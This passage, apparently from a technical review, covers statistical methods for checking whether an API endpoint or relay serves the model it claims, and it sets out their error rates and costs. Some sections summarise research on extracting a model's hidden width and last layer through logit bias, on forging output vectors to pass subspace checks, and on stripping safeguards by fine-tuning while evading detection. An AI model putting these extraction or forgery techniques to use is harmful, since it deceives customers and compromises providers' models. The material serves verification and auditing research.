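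A smaller sample also makes substitutes harder to detect. In the earlier test with 30 queries, the claimed model outputs "42" 60% of the time and the substitute 30%, and the verifier misses 4.0% of substitutes. If ten of the thirty answers are unusable, the best test on the other twenty that keeps false alarms within 5% misses 22.8%.

Miao and colleagues keep malformed answers by adding a category to their chi-squared test for answers that are malformed, missing, out of range or not among the options. The reference sample then determines how many such answers to expect. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 stored answers to a probe fall into this category. One such answer among the endpoint's 50 adds 0.5 to the statistic, and five add 27, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 16.9 for a probe with ten categories. If the reference has no such answers, a single one from the endpoint can cause a rejection, as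 any rare answer can in this test.

To identify a substitute, Miao and colleagues add 0.5 to every stored count, much as Parikh adds 0.1. This keeps a single invalid answer from ruling out a candidate that gave none in the stored data. With 1,000 stored answers and ten categories, such a candidate's probability of an invalid answer becomes 0.5/1,005, or about 0.05%.

If the test counts format failures as behaviour, a provider's formatting can affect the result. When Miao and colleagues instructed the genuine DeepSeek Flash to answer in JSON, a structured data format, it passed at most one of 100 audits. The instruction may have changed the model's choices as well as the format of its answers.

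### Different lengths and tokenizers

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts agree, so it needs texts of equal length. Gao and colleagues pad the end of shorter answers with a special token up to the maximum length, which makes length count as evidence. Suppose the claimed model always stops after 20 tokens and the substitute after 30. At each position from 21 to 30, the claimed model always has the padding token and the substitute never does, which adds at least 1 to the distance between them. Cutting every answer to 20 tokens would remove this evidence. But padding can also make an honest provider fail the test if the provider limits answers to fewer tokens than the reference does.

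Padding doesn't help when the models use different tokenizers, so Gao and colleagues convert the answers to characters and compare up to about 1,000 characters instead of 50 tokens. The conversion doesn't increase false alarms, because applying the same fixed rule to texts with the same distribution gives results with the same distribution. But it reduces power. In their experiments, the test was worse at detecting quantization and watermarks when it compared characters instead of tokens.

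One likely reason is that words have different lengths. If each word is one token, "hot and dry" and "warm and dry" match at two of three positions. Character by character, they don't match at any position, because the extra letter in "warm" shifts everything after it.

When one model replaced another, the test missed swaps only within the Llama family. Its power was 75% for distinguishing Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B and 76% for distinguishing Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B.

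These Llama models share a tokenizer, so the conversion was unnecessary for those pairs. Even when the tokenizers differ, the verifier can run both sets of texts through the claimed model's tokenizer and compare the resulting tokens, which keeps "and dry" aligned in the example above. For a closed model with no public tokenizer, splitting the text at spaces would also keep those words aligned. An added or missing word would still shift the text after it.

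### Lists of probabilities that do not overlap

When a token is missing from one answer's list of log-probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* fills the gap with the lowest value in that list. This can hide a large difference. Suppose two endpoints return only their top token. One always returns "yes" and the other always returns "no", both with a log-probability of −0.1. Each missing token is also assigned −0.1, so the measured distance is zero even though the endpoints never agree. Longer lists reduce the problem, and the verifier can also compare how often each token appears in the lists.

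Lists of different lengths cause the opposite error. If the endpoint returns five tokens and the reference returns twenty, the fifteen tokens missing from the endpoint's list are given its fifth token's value, while the reference has their true, lower values. An honest endpoint would then fail the test almost every time. The verifier should cut the longer list to five tokens before filling any gaps.

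### Token counts as evidence

A difference between tokenizers can itself be useful evidence. A verifier can look for one without seeing any tokens, because many endpoints report how many input tokens they counted in each request. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether these counts reveal if two endpoints serve models from the same family. Chen sent each endpoint 30 texts, including English, Chinese, code and emoji, and requested one output token for each.

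A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request, so the score has to ignore constant differences. If $c_A(x_i)$ and $c_B(x_i)$ are the two counts for text $x_i$, the offset is $d_i=c_B(x_i)-c_A(x_i)$. With $m$ as the most common offset and $V$ as the set of texts for which both counts are available, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf 1[d_i=m]$$

For example, if one endpoint counts 10, 25, 40 and 8 tokens and the other counts 17, 32, 47 and 16, the offsets are 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the score is 0.75.

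Chen gives no score, rather than a score of zero, if fewer than 20 texts or less than 80% of all texts have both counts. With 30 texts, the 80% rule requires at least 24, so the 20-text minimum never matters. He measured every pair of endpoints three times and classified a pair only if all three runs gave a score.

On the 12 pairs used for development, pairs from the same family had average scores of at least 0.79, and the others at most 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 and then tested 12 new pairs, only six of which gave a score in every run. Of those six, the test recognised two of the four same-family pairs and correctly separated both pairs from different families. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are very wide, at 15–85% for recognising a family and 34–100% for telling two families apart.

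The other six pairs failed for reasons unrelated to the models' tokenizers. Some requests exceeded the account's rate limits, the account's data policy blocked an endpoint in one pair, and Gemini endpoints often answered without reporting a count. Of the 2,160 requests for the new pairs, 189 failed and another 157 succeeded but returned no count.

Scoring missing data as zero would have made the test look better at separating families. Four of the six excluded pairs came from different families, so the test would have "separated" six pairs out of six instead of two out of two, without any additional evidence. It would also have wrongly separated the two excluded pairs that came from the same family. Chen's rule is a safer way to handle network failures than treating missing answers as malformed. But a verifier should report how many tests gave no score, because a provider could avoid a bad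 score by withholding its counts.

For checking one exact model, the high scores are a bigger problem than the low ones. Gemma 4 26B and 31B scored 1.0, as did Ministral 3B and 8B, so a provider could replace the larger model in either pair with the smaller one without changing the pattern of token counts. The two same-family pairs that scored low are also different models, so a test for the exact model should separate them. Token counts are therefore an easy way to detect a change of tokenizer, but matching counts are weak evidence that the claimed model is running. A dishonest relay can also report false counts.

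### What a model's width reveals

At its last step, a language model turns a hidden vector $h$ of $d$ numbers into $v$ logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W$:

$$\ell=Wh$$

The model's hidden width, $d$, is usually much smaller than $v$, which restricts the logits the model can produce. For example, a toy model with three tokens and a width of one might have $W=(2,1,-3)$. If $h$ is 0.5, the logits are (1, 0.5, −1.5), and if $h$ is −1, they are (−2, −1, 3). Whatever the prompt, the logits lie on the same line in three-dimensional space. In a real model, they lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of a $v$-dimensional space.

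*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) both showed in March 2024 that outsiders could exploit this. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant within each vector, and subtracting the vector's average removes that constant.

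To measure the width $d$, the verifier collects full vectors from many different prompts. Each new vector adds a dimension until the vectors span $d$ dimensions, and every later one is a combination of those already collected. The smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768. Its first 700 vectors would normally span 700 dimensions, as would 700 vectors from any wider model, so the verifier needs more than 768 vectors to see the number of dimensions stop growing.

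Rounding errors make the stopping point hard to identify, so Carlini and colleagues compute the singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and look for the sharpest drop. For five of six open models, the result was within one of the true width. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, the result was 757 instead of 768. At its default precision, the model effectively used 757 directions, and the other eleven became visible only in a more precise calculation.

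Bad data can also make the estimated width too high. Finlayson and colleagues measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo but guessed that the true value was 4,096, a power of two. About 500 corrupted vectors would explain the gap, since each could add a dimension. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out that the dimension of the subspace can also exceed the number of dimensions that carry information if the model contains a narrower nonlinear layer.

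A matching width is weak evidence that the hosted model is the claimed one. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are unrelated models, but both have a width of 4,096. A provider can also fake a larger width by adding small random components to the hidden vector and extra columns to $W$. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make the smallest GPT-2 model appear to have a width of 1,024.

### Checking one vector against known weights

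A verifier who already knows $W$ doesn't need to measure the width, and can check a single full vector $\ell$ by finding the hidden vector that fits it best:

$$r=\min_h\lVert \ell-Wh\rVert$$

If the claimed model produced the vector, the residual $r$ is close to zero. In the toy example, suppose the claimed model has $W=(1,3,-4)$ but the endpoint returns (1, 0.5, −1.5). The closest point on the claimed model's line is about (0.33, 0.98, −1.31), which leaves a residual of 0.85.

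One vector is enough because it provides far more equations than unknowns. For Llama 3 70B, each of the vector's 128,256 entries gives one equation, and there are only 8,192 unknowns. The top 20 log-probabilities are useless for this check because 8,192 unknowns can normally fit any 20 values exactly.

Finlayson and colleagues found that one output from a training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it. The verifier doesn't need to know the prompt. A hidden system prompt changes $h$ but not $W$, so it can't cause a false alarm here, although it would in most text-based tests.

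For the same reason, the check can't detect changes that leave $W$ unchanged. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024) compared 300 output vectors with the last layer of Google's Gemma model, using a measure that in effect counts the dimensions the vectors add to the layer's subspace. Vectors from Gemma added 1, and so did vectors from versions with fine-tuned middle layers. Fine-tuning the last layer raised the number to 11 or 12, and vectors from Gemma-2 added 300. A provider could therefore remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and still pass the check, as long as it didn't change the last layer.

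A dishonest provider can also forge the result by moving a substitute's output vector to the nearest point in the claimed model's subspace. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter check. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, so the verifier can undo the stretching and check whether the vector has the standard length.

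One test compared four open models with different vocabularies. It matched the models on the tokens they shared and moved each model's outputs into the others' subspaces, as a forger would. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude.

The ellipse protects against forgery only for closed models, because anyone with the weights can calculate it. An outside verifier doesn't have a closed model's ellipse either, unless the developer shares it. Reconstructing it from outputs would take about 34 million samples for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, at an estimated cost of more than $16 million. The calculation would then take thousands of years with current methods.

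### What providers expose now

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned full vectors, even in 2024. The two teams reconstructed the vectors using logit bias, an option that lets users raise the logits of chosen tokens until they appear in the list of most likely ones. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published two months later, also found log-probabilities for all the xAI models available through OpenRouter and for many open models, but in lists of at most 20 tokens.

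Even if an endpoint offers both log-probabilities and logit bias, checking one vector takes many queries. The verifier needs values for more than $d$ tokens, plus one token that appears in every list to link them. For Llama 3 8B, that means at least 216 queries with lists of 20 tokens, or 1,025 with lists of five. For a closed model, the verifier would first have to reconstruct the subspace from the official endpoint, which would take about 100 million queries for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, by Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 estimates.

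## How can a test allow for honest variation in the same model?

Most of the tests described so far check whether an endpoint's answers have exactly the same distribution as the reference's. An honest endpoint's answers rarely do, because different chips, other users' requests in the same batch, lower numerical precision, a hidden system prompt or another temperature can shift the answer probabilities. A test usually misses a small shift when the sample is small, but detects it when the sample is large.

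### More queries, more unwanted rejections

Suppose the claimed model answers "42" to a probe 60% of the time. An honest endpoint gives that answer 58% of the time because of a harmless difference in its serving stack, while a dishonest endpoint serves a substitute model that gives it 55% of the time. The verifier runs the usual one-sided 5% test against a share of exactly 60%.

| Queries | Honest endpoint (58%) rejected | Substitute (55%) rejected |
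|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| 300 | 16% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100% |

The test works as designed, since it guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only for an endpoint at exactly 60%. But no number of queries in the table gives a useful result. With 1,000 queries, the verifier catches nearly every substitute and also wrongly flags more than a third of the honest endpoints.

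Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, show the same effect with a real model. They asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 answers to each question, the share of "yes" was 87.0% without the dots and 94.8% with them. One caption in the paper also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole gap. By the normal approximation, about 290 answers to each question are enough to detect a gap of this size with 5% error rates.

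### Is a low-precision copy still the claimed model?

A verifier must define honest variation before it can allow for it, and researchers disagree most about numerical precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats a slightly different temperature as an honest adjustment, but calls serving a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit reference a "same-weights cheat". Miao and colleagues include quantized variants among the cheaper models that a dishonest relay might serve. Bruckner notes that earlier work by Cai and colleagues listed quantization as a substitution attack, alongside smaller models and older versions.

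Other papers are more lenient. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) counts 8-bit weights, a new temperature and an added system prompt among benign serving changes. Fang and colleagues accept "reasonable variation due to wrappers, temperature, and backend deployment". Lu and colleagues take a middle position and accept a low-precision version only if the developer released it.

Each position gives a different null hypothesis. Write $P_\theta$ for the claimed model's answer distribution under configuration $\theta$, which covers precision, hardware, system prompt and sampling settings, and $Q$ for the endpoint's distribution. The strict null and the tolerant null are

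$$H_0:\ Q=P_{\theta_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_0:\ Q=P_\theta\ \text{for some }\theta\in\Theta_0$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reference configuration and $\Theta_0$ is the set of acceptable ones. Statisticians call the tolerant version a composite null. A test of it has to keep false alarms within the limit for every configuration in $\Theta_0$, including the one that looks most like a substitute.

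Rejecting a 4-bit endpoint is a false alarm if $\Theta_0$ includes 4-bit weights and a detection if it doesn't. Likewise, the nine quantized endpoints that passed the knowledge-boundary test of Fang and colleagues are either all correct acceptances or all misses. The answer depends on what the provider promised, so a statistical test can't determine which. A customer who chose a cheap host for an open model may expect 8-bit weights, while one who pays full price for 16-bit weights has reason to complain about getting 8-bit ones.

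### How far ordinary settings move the answers

Miao and colleagues measured how the results of their five-probe test change when a relay serves the right model with the wrong settings. They collected reference answers with no system prompt, a temperature of 1, a limit of 1,024 output tokens and a top-p of 0.8. (This top-p restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability.) They tried 26 changes to these settings and ran 100 audits of 250 queries each for every combination of model and change.

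| Changes | Examples | Audits that the unchanged model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Neutral system prompt, temperature of 0.8 to 1.2, output limit of 16 tokens | At least 69% for Claude Sonnet 5.5; far fewer under some changes for the other three models |
| Moderate | Instructions to answer directly, in lower case or in JSON | 0–1% for DeepSeek Flash; widely varying for Claude and GLM-5.3 |
| Large | A persona, a long irrelevant context, a temperature near 0 | 0% for GPT-6 Sol; 0–6% for GLM-5.3; mostly 0% for Claude and DeepSeek, but 100% under some changes |

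Even Claude's 69% means that, under one minor change, the test rejected the genuine model in 31% of audits, six times the intended rate. Claude may also be less robust than it looks, because the team tried all 26 changes only on GLM and DeepSeek. Claude and GPT-6 Sol were each tested with 13 changes, none of them to temperature or top-p, so Claude's minor changes were only two system prompts and two output limits.

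Some of the large changes, such as an instruction to always pick the first option, hardly count as honest variation. The minor changes are more worrying because a relay could make them without meaning to deceive anyone. A verifier can avoid some false alarms by requesting the same settings from both endpoints, but the relay may ignore the request.

Changing a model's temperature can alter its longer answers as much as switching to another model. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models using the squared Hellinger distance between numerical summaries of their answers, where 1 means no overlap. Lowering one model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved it by 0.975 on average, while two models from the same family were 0.943 apart. Lowering it to 0.7 moved the model by 0.992, slightly more than the average distance between models from different families (0.988). A threshold on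 a distance like this one therefore cannot accept the same model at every temperature and still reject every other model.

### A null made of rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues build a composite null for the Fisher question. The verifier lists harmless rewordings, such as "Prof. Ronald A. Fisher worked as a biostatistician", and treats any probability of "yes" that one of them produces as acceptable. These probabilities are unknown, so the verifier samples $m$ rewordings, asks each one $r$ times, and records the shares $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$. If $\hat p'$ is the share of "yes" for the question under test, the statistic is its distance from the nearest rewording:

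$$T=\min_{j}\,|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

The test rejects if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Suppose three rewordings give shares of 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. A question with a share of 0.93 passes because it is 0.02 from its nearest neighbours. A share of 0.80 fails because even the closest of the three is 0.07 away.

Two things can cause a false alarm. The sampled rewordings may leave a gap in the acceptable range, or the estimated shares may be off. If the acceptable probabilities are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is large, then

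$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon-\sqrt{\ln r/r}}{b-a}\right)^{m}+\frac{2m}{\sqrt r}$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $m$ rewordings is close enough, and it decreases as $m$ grows. The second term allows for estimation error, and it increases with $m$ because each rewording adds another estimated share that could be wrong.

Because of the second term, the guarantee requires a very large number of queries. In one run with a budget of five million queries, the procedure chose 26 rewordings, 192,307 repeats of each and a threshold of 0.085. The second term is then 0.119, still slightly above the 10% target. According to the paper, a valid guarantee needs a budget of at least two million queries. The whole experiment took about 20 million answers, 100 hours on one graphics chip and $200.

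As intended, the test rarely flagged the added dots, but with enough queries it could detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and it detected "eugenicist" more easily. Most of the queries are needed because the proof allows for the worst case at every step. The proof also assumes an even spread, but the measured shares were visibly uneven.

The method compares two questions put to one model, but a verifier could adapt it to test endpoints by replacing the rewordings with acceptable configurations of the claimed model. The verifier would run the reference under each configuration and reject the endpoint only if its answers were far from the reference's answers under every configuration.

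### A tolerance margin

A simpler remedy is to accept any endpoint whose distribution is within a fixed distance of the reference's, as Richter and colleagues did with the tolerance in their sequential test. In the "42" example, the verifier might accept any share from 57% to 63%. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% for all of these endpoints, the verifier calculates the threshold for 57% instead of 60%. The table shows how many queries are needed to keep both error rates at 5%, using the normal approximation.

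| Substitute's share of "42" | No margin | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 34 |
| 55% | 1,055 | 6,700 |
| 58% | 6,500 | Accepted by design |

Allowing a margin for honest variation adds almost no queries to a test when the substitute is very different from the claimed model, but it adds many when the substitute is only just outside the margin. A verifier who has a few dozen queries and is looking for outright swaps can therefore allow a margin.

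The cost is higher if the probe has many possible answers and the verifier doesn't know the substitute. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) works out the worst case for a test that must accept every distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the reference and reject every one beyond $\varepsilon_2$. With $k$ possible answers and a known reference, the number of queries is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

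$$\frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{k}{\ln k}\max(\rho,\rho^2),\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}$$

With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and $\varepsilon_2=0.3$, this gives about 4,000 queries with no tolerance, 7,600 with a tolerance of 0.03 and 17,400 with a tolerance of 0.1. Like the figures in the earlier table of worst cases, these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

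A margin also lets the verifier treat a pass as evidence for the provider's claim. In an ordinary test, a pass may only mean that the sample was too small. Equivalence testing reverses the hypotheses, so the null is that the endpoint differs from the reference by at least the margin, and the endpoint passes only if this null is rejected. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because equivalence "must be demonstrated". The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and requires both to reject. The 5% limit then applies to the chance of passing an endpoint outside the margin, which here is a miss.

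The verifier does not have to set the margin in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin that its data support. For the "42" probe, this margin is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. At the 5% level, an endpoint that answers "42" in 590 of 1,000 queries is within 3.6 percentage points of the claimed model's 60%. An endpoint that answers "42" in 18 of 30 queries matches the 60% exactly, but the verifier can only say that it is within 15 points.

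### Measuring how much an honest endpoint varies

The most direct way for the verifier to choose the margin is to query an honest endpoint twice and count the differences. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* with safety benchmarks, which are sets of test questions whose answers are marked as passed or failed by a program called a judge. They collected answers at temperature 0 and later repeated the collection on 16 endpoints, with 500 questions for each.

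On a benchmark of harmful requests, where a trained classifier judges the answers, the median endpoint got a different mark on 2.8% of questions when tested a second time. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, where the judge measures how similar the answer is to reference texts and applies a cutoff, the median was 25%. A small change of wording can push an answer across the cutoff, so much of the variation probably comes from the judge rather than the model. A verifier who rejected any endpoint with more than 10% disagreement would accept at least half of the endpoints under the first judge and reject at least half under the second.

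Using these baselines, the method separated 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate two catalogue entries whose answers differed on 8.0–9.4% of questions, because each entry's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 10.0–10.2%. The two names probably refer to the same weights, but a test for exact agreement would have classified them as different.

Where possible, the baseline should come from the endpoint being judged. One endpoint disagreed with its own answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of the misconception questions. Resampling that endpoint's answers gave an expected disagreement of 2.0%, so its behaviour had clearly changed. Compared with the 25% median, 33.6% would have looked only slightly high.

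A baseline built from repeated queries to one official endpoint measures how much that endpoint varies, but not how much an honest relay with different chips or a different system prompt would differ from it. The verifier can account for some of that difference by varying the settings during calibration, or by placing the threshold at a quantile of the scores from many honest endpoints.

### Choosing evidence that settings barely affect

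A test can also use probes whose answers hardly change between honest configurations, as Fang and colleagues do in their knowledge-boundary test. In the trials with altered instructions, temperatures and documents, this test rejected none of the 30 honest endpoints and still caught every substitution, while the Hamming test rejected 29 of the 30. With 30 trials, the knowledge-boundary test's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

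*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the tools they choose. Tools are outside programs that many models can call, for instance to send an email. Models have stable preferences, probably acquired in training, among tools that would do a job equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for an email. The verifier sends 20 neutral requests, each offering several such tools, and repeats each request 50 times with the tools in random order. The verifier then counts the choices and compares them with the reference model's using a permutation test. Replies without a tool call, or with a malformed one, count as separate outcomes.

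Among 36 open models, the test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. When the team added hidden system prompts to five unchanged models, the test raised false alarms in 7% of cases, against 67% for the Hamming test and 53% for the rank test of Zhu and colleagues. This is good evidence that system prompts change tool choices less than they change wording, although it comes from only five small models. The test needs 1,000 queries, and its null hypothesis is still exact equality, so if a system prompt shifts the choices even slightly, the test will detect the shift given enough queries.

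### Accepting a model at any temperature

DistDNA, a method from Hu and colleagues, allows for changes in temperature by storing the claimed model's answers at several settings. It sends 20 prompts four times each, for a total of 80 queries. A separate program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and the verifier compares these lists prompt by prompt using the maximum mean discrepancy. DistDNA stores eight samples from each known model, collected at random temperatures and top-p values between 0.7 and 1. The endpoint's distance from a model is its distance from the nearest of these eight samples, much as Acharyya and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest rewording.

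With 115 models on the list and 36 combinations of temperature and top-p at the endpoint, the nearest sample belonged to the right model 81.3% of the time. To handle models missing from the list, the team trained a second program to recognise when the nearest match is poor. They trained it at eight of the 36 settings, set its threshold at another eight and measured its errors at the remaining 20. They did this with 30 models, leaving six off the list in each round.

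| Intended acceptance of listed models | Listed models rejected | Unlisted models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.8% | 52.2% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 35.5% |
| 80% | 15.5% | 18.3% |

A plain distance threshold at the 95% target did much worse than the trained program, accepting 83.5% of unlisted models and rejecting 5.0% of listed ones. But even with the trained program, a verifier who wants few false alarms will accept about half of unlisted models.

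A test of one provider's claim would have slightly different error rates from these. An unlisted model counts as accepted if it passes under any name on the list, but a provider benefits only if the model passes under the claimed name, so the miss rate for a typical claim should be lower. The false-alarm rate is higher, because at the 95% target the method both accepted a listed model and named it correctly in only 86.4% of cases, so an honest provider would fail 13.6% of the time.

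### When the conversation changes the answers

A model's answers also depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the claimed model may not match reference answers that verifiers collected, as they normally do, in fresh conversations. This matters when a verifier suspects that a relay answers the first few messages with the claimed model and then switches to a cheaper one, because the verifier can only detect the switch late in a conversation.

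Tian tested nine unchanged models after four rounds of conversation. The verifier asked for coin tosses and random numbers and used a threshold that would reject 5% of fresh conversations. It rejected Gemma 3 27B every time, MiniMax M3 53% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 28% of the time. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. The Hamming test rejected each of the nine models in 55–100% of runs. A simplified version of the knowledge-boundary test rejected the two unchanged models it was tried on in only 3% of long conversations and still detected 97% of substitutes.

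Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, gives the reference the same history. The verifier sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint $m$ times and collects $m$ replies. A scoring program rates how much each reply resembles the claimed model's writing. If $L$ of the references score lower than the relay's reply and $E$ score exactly the same, the relay's reply gets the rank

$$u=\frac{L+V(E+1)}{m+1}$$

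where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution, so $u$ is uniform whatever the scoring program does. A low $u$ is evidence of a substitute. The verifier repeats this for several messages and combines the values with Fisher's method. The idea is close to the rank test of Zhu and colleagues, but it needs no local copy and therefore works for closed models.

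A single reply is weak evidence. With four references, even if a substitute always scores lowest, its $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and so falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Combining four replies with Fisher's method would detect such a substitute 96% of the time.

LINEUP caught 81% of substitutes after four replies, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models. The rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax M3 replaced Sol to 97% when GPT-6 Luna did. LINEUP also rejected 5.6% of 160 honest conversations. An audit uses four replies from the relay and 16 from the official endpoint, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

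The choice of scoring program also determines how strict the test is about a model's configuration. With a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing, LINEUP rejected open models with 8-bit weights, a different temperature or an added system prompt in 0–14% of conversations, not far from the 5–7% it rejected with no change. When the score was the probability that the claimed model assigned to the text, LINEUP rejected the model every time its temperature was changed. A verifier can therefore use the same procedure to test for either the model or its exact configuration.

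LINEUP assumes that the official endpoint hasn't changed between the relay's reply and the reference replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the relay's replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. He blames the delay, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject at least three of 24 about 12% of the time, and that run also used a different reasoning setting. Collecting the references within minutes costs nothing extra and removes the doubt about whether the endpoint changed in between.

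## What if the provider serves another model only some of the time?

A relay that switches models partway through a conversation uses the substitute for only some requests, which is called partial substitution. This saves the provider less money than a full swap but leaves the verifier with much less evidence.

Suppose the provider sends each request to the substitute with probability $\pi$, whatever the request contains. If $P(y)$ is the claimed model's probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ the substitute's, the endpoint gives that answer with probability

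$$Q_\pi(y)=(1-\pi)\,P(y)+\pi\,R(y)$$

If the provider sends a share $\pi$ of queries to a substitute model, the total variation distance between the endpoint and the claimed model is $\pi$ times the distance between the two models. In the "42" example, the claimed model answers "42" 60% of the time and the substitute 30%, so if the substitute serves 15% of queries, the endpoint answers "42" 55.5% of the time. The usual 30-query test, which rejects the claimed model if 13 or fewer answers are "42", detects this about 12% of the time. Keeping the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each takes about 1,300 queries, compared with 27 for a full substitution.

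### Two ways the cost can grow

The cost rises so steeply because the verifier has to see a small shift through chance variation. After $n$ queries, the substitute has lowered the expected number of "42"s by $0.3\pi n$, while the count varies by chance by about $0.49\sqrt n$. To keep the shift equally large compared with the variation, the verifier needs four times as many queries whenever the share halves. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives the general formula for small shares:

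$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\pi^2\,\chi^2(R\,\|\,P)},\qquad \chi^2(R\,\|\,P)=\sum_y\frac{(R(y)-P(y))^2}{P(y)}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the permitted error rates, and both are 1.645 when each rate is 5%. In the example $\chi^2$ is 0.375, so the formula gives 1,283 queries for a 15% share.

An answer that the substitute gives often and the claimed model rarely adds a large term to $\chi^2$, because $P(y)$ is in the denominator. If the claimed model never gives the answer, the term is infinite and the formula no longer applies. The verifier then only has to wait for one such answer. If half of the substitute's answers are of this kind, $n$ queries produce at least one with probability

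$$1-\left(1-\frac{\pi}{2}\right)^n$$

For a 15% share and 40 queries, this is 96%. The number of queries needed now grows only as $1/\pi$, so halving the share doubles it.

| Share of requests substituted | Queries if both models give the same answers at different rates ("42" example) | Queries if half the substitute's answers never come from the claimed model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 5 |
| 50% | 120 | 11 |
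| 25% | 470 | 23 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 39 |
| 5% | 11,600 | 119 |

The middle column keeps both error rates at 5%, by the normal approximation. The right-hand column gives 95% detection with no false alarms.

It is a strong assumption that the claimed model never gives one of these telltale answers. If it gives one even 1% of the time, rejecting at the first one causes too many false alarms, as it did with malformed answers. Requiring three telltale answers before rejecting solves that problem, but it lowers the chance of detecting the 15% share in 40 queries from 96% to 66%, and the verifier needs 74 queries to get back to 95%. Rejecting at the first telltale answer in 40 queries keeps false alarms to at most 5% only if the claimed model gives such answers no more than about 0.13% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 reference answers with no telltale ones.

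### What tests have detected at small shares

IRIS, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for short random strings and uses a classifier to score how untypical each one is of the claimed model. Any string that scores above a threshold counts as telltale. Among 17 models on OpenRouter, the typical pair of claimed model and substitute needed about 64 queries when the substitute served 5% of them, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. This is the $1/\pi$ pattern, which needs fewer queries. The target was an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, which corresponds to false-positive and false-negative rates of roughly 12% each if the scores are normally distributed. The figures exclude pairs of models that the strings separate poorly.

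The version meant for real audits uses 80 queries and limits false alarms. When the substitute answered 30% of queries, the test detected 85% of substitutions, with 1.7% false alarms. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of claimed and substitute models, mostly pairs of close relatives or pairs whose claimed model has no distinctive habits. A provider would probably choose a close relative, so the 85% is optimistic. The verifier doesn't need to know the substitute in advance. When the team removed it from the classifier's list, the test still detected 78% of substitutions.

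The frequency of telltale answers also gives an estimate of the share. If a fraction $f$ of the endpoint's answers are telltale, compared with $a$ for the claimed model and $b$ for the substitute, then

$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-a}{b-a}$$

With $a=1\%$, $b=50\%$ and $f=12\%$, the estimated share is 22%. If the verifier doesn't know which model is the substitute, $b$ could be as high as 100%, so the data only show that the share is probably at least 11%.

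Related models are hard for other tests to detect too. *API-TAIL* scores the endpoint's text with a local copy of the claimed model. When the claimed model's previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served 10% of requests, the test detected it 33% or 69% of the time with 200 requests, depending on the prompts, and 62% or 93% of the time with 400. On long answers from the developer's own platform, detection never exceeded 7%, regardless of the substitute's share or the number of requests.

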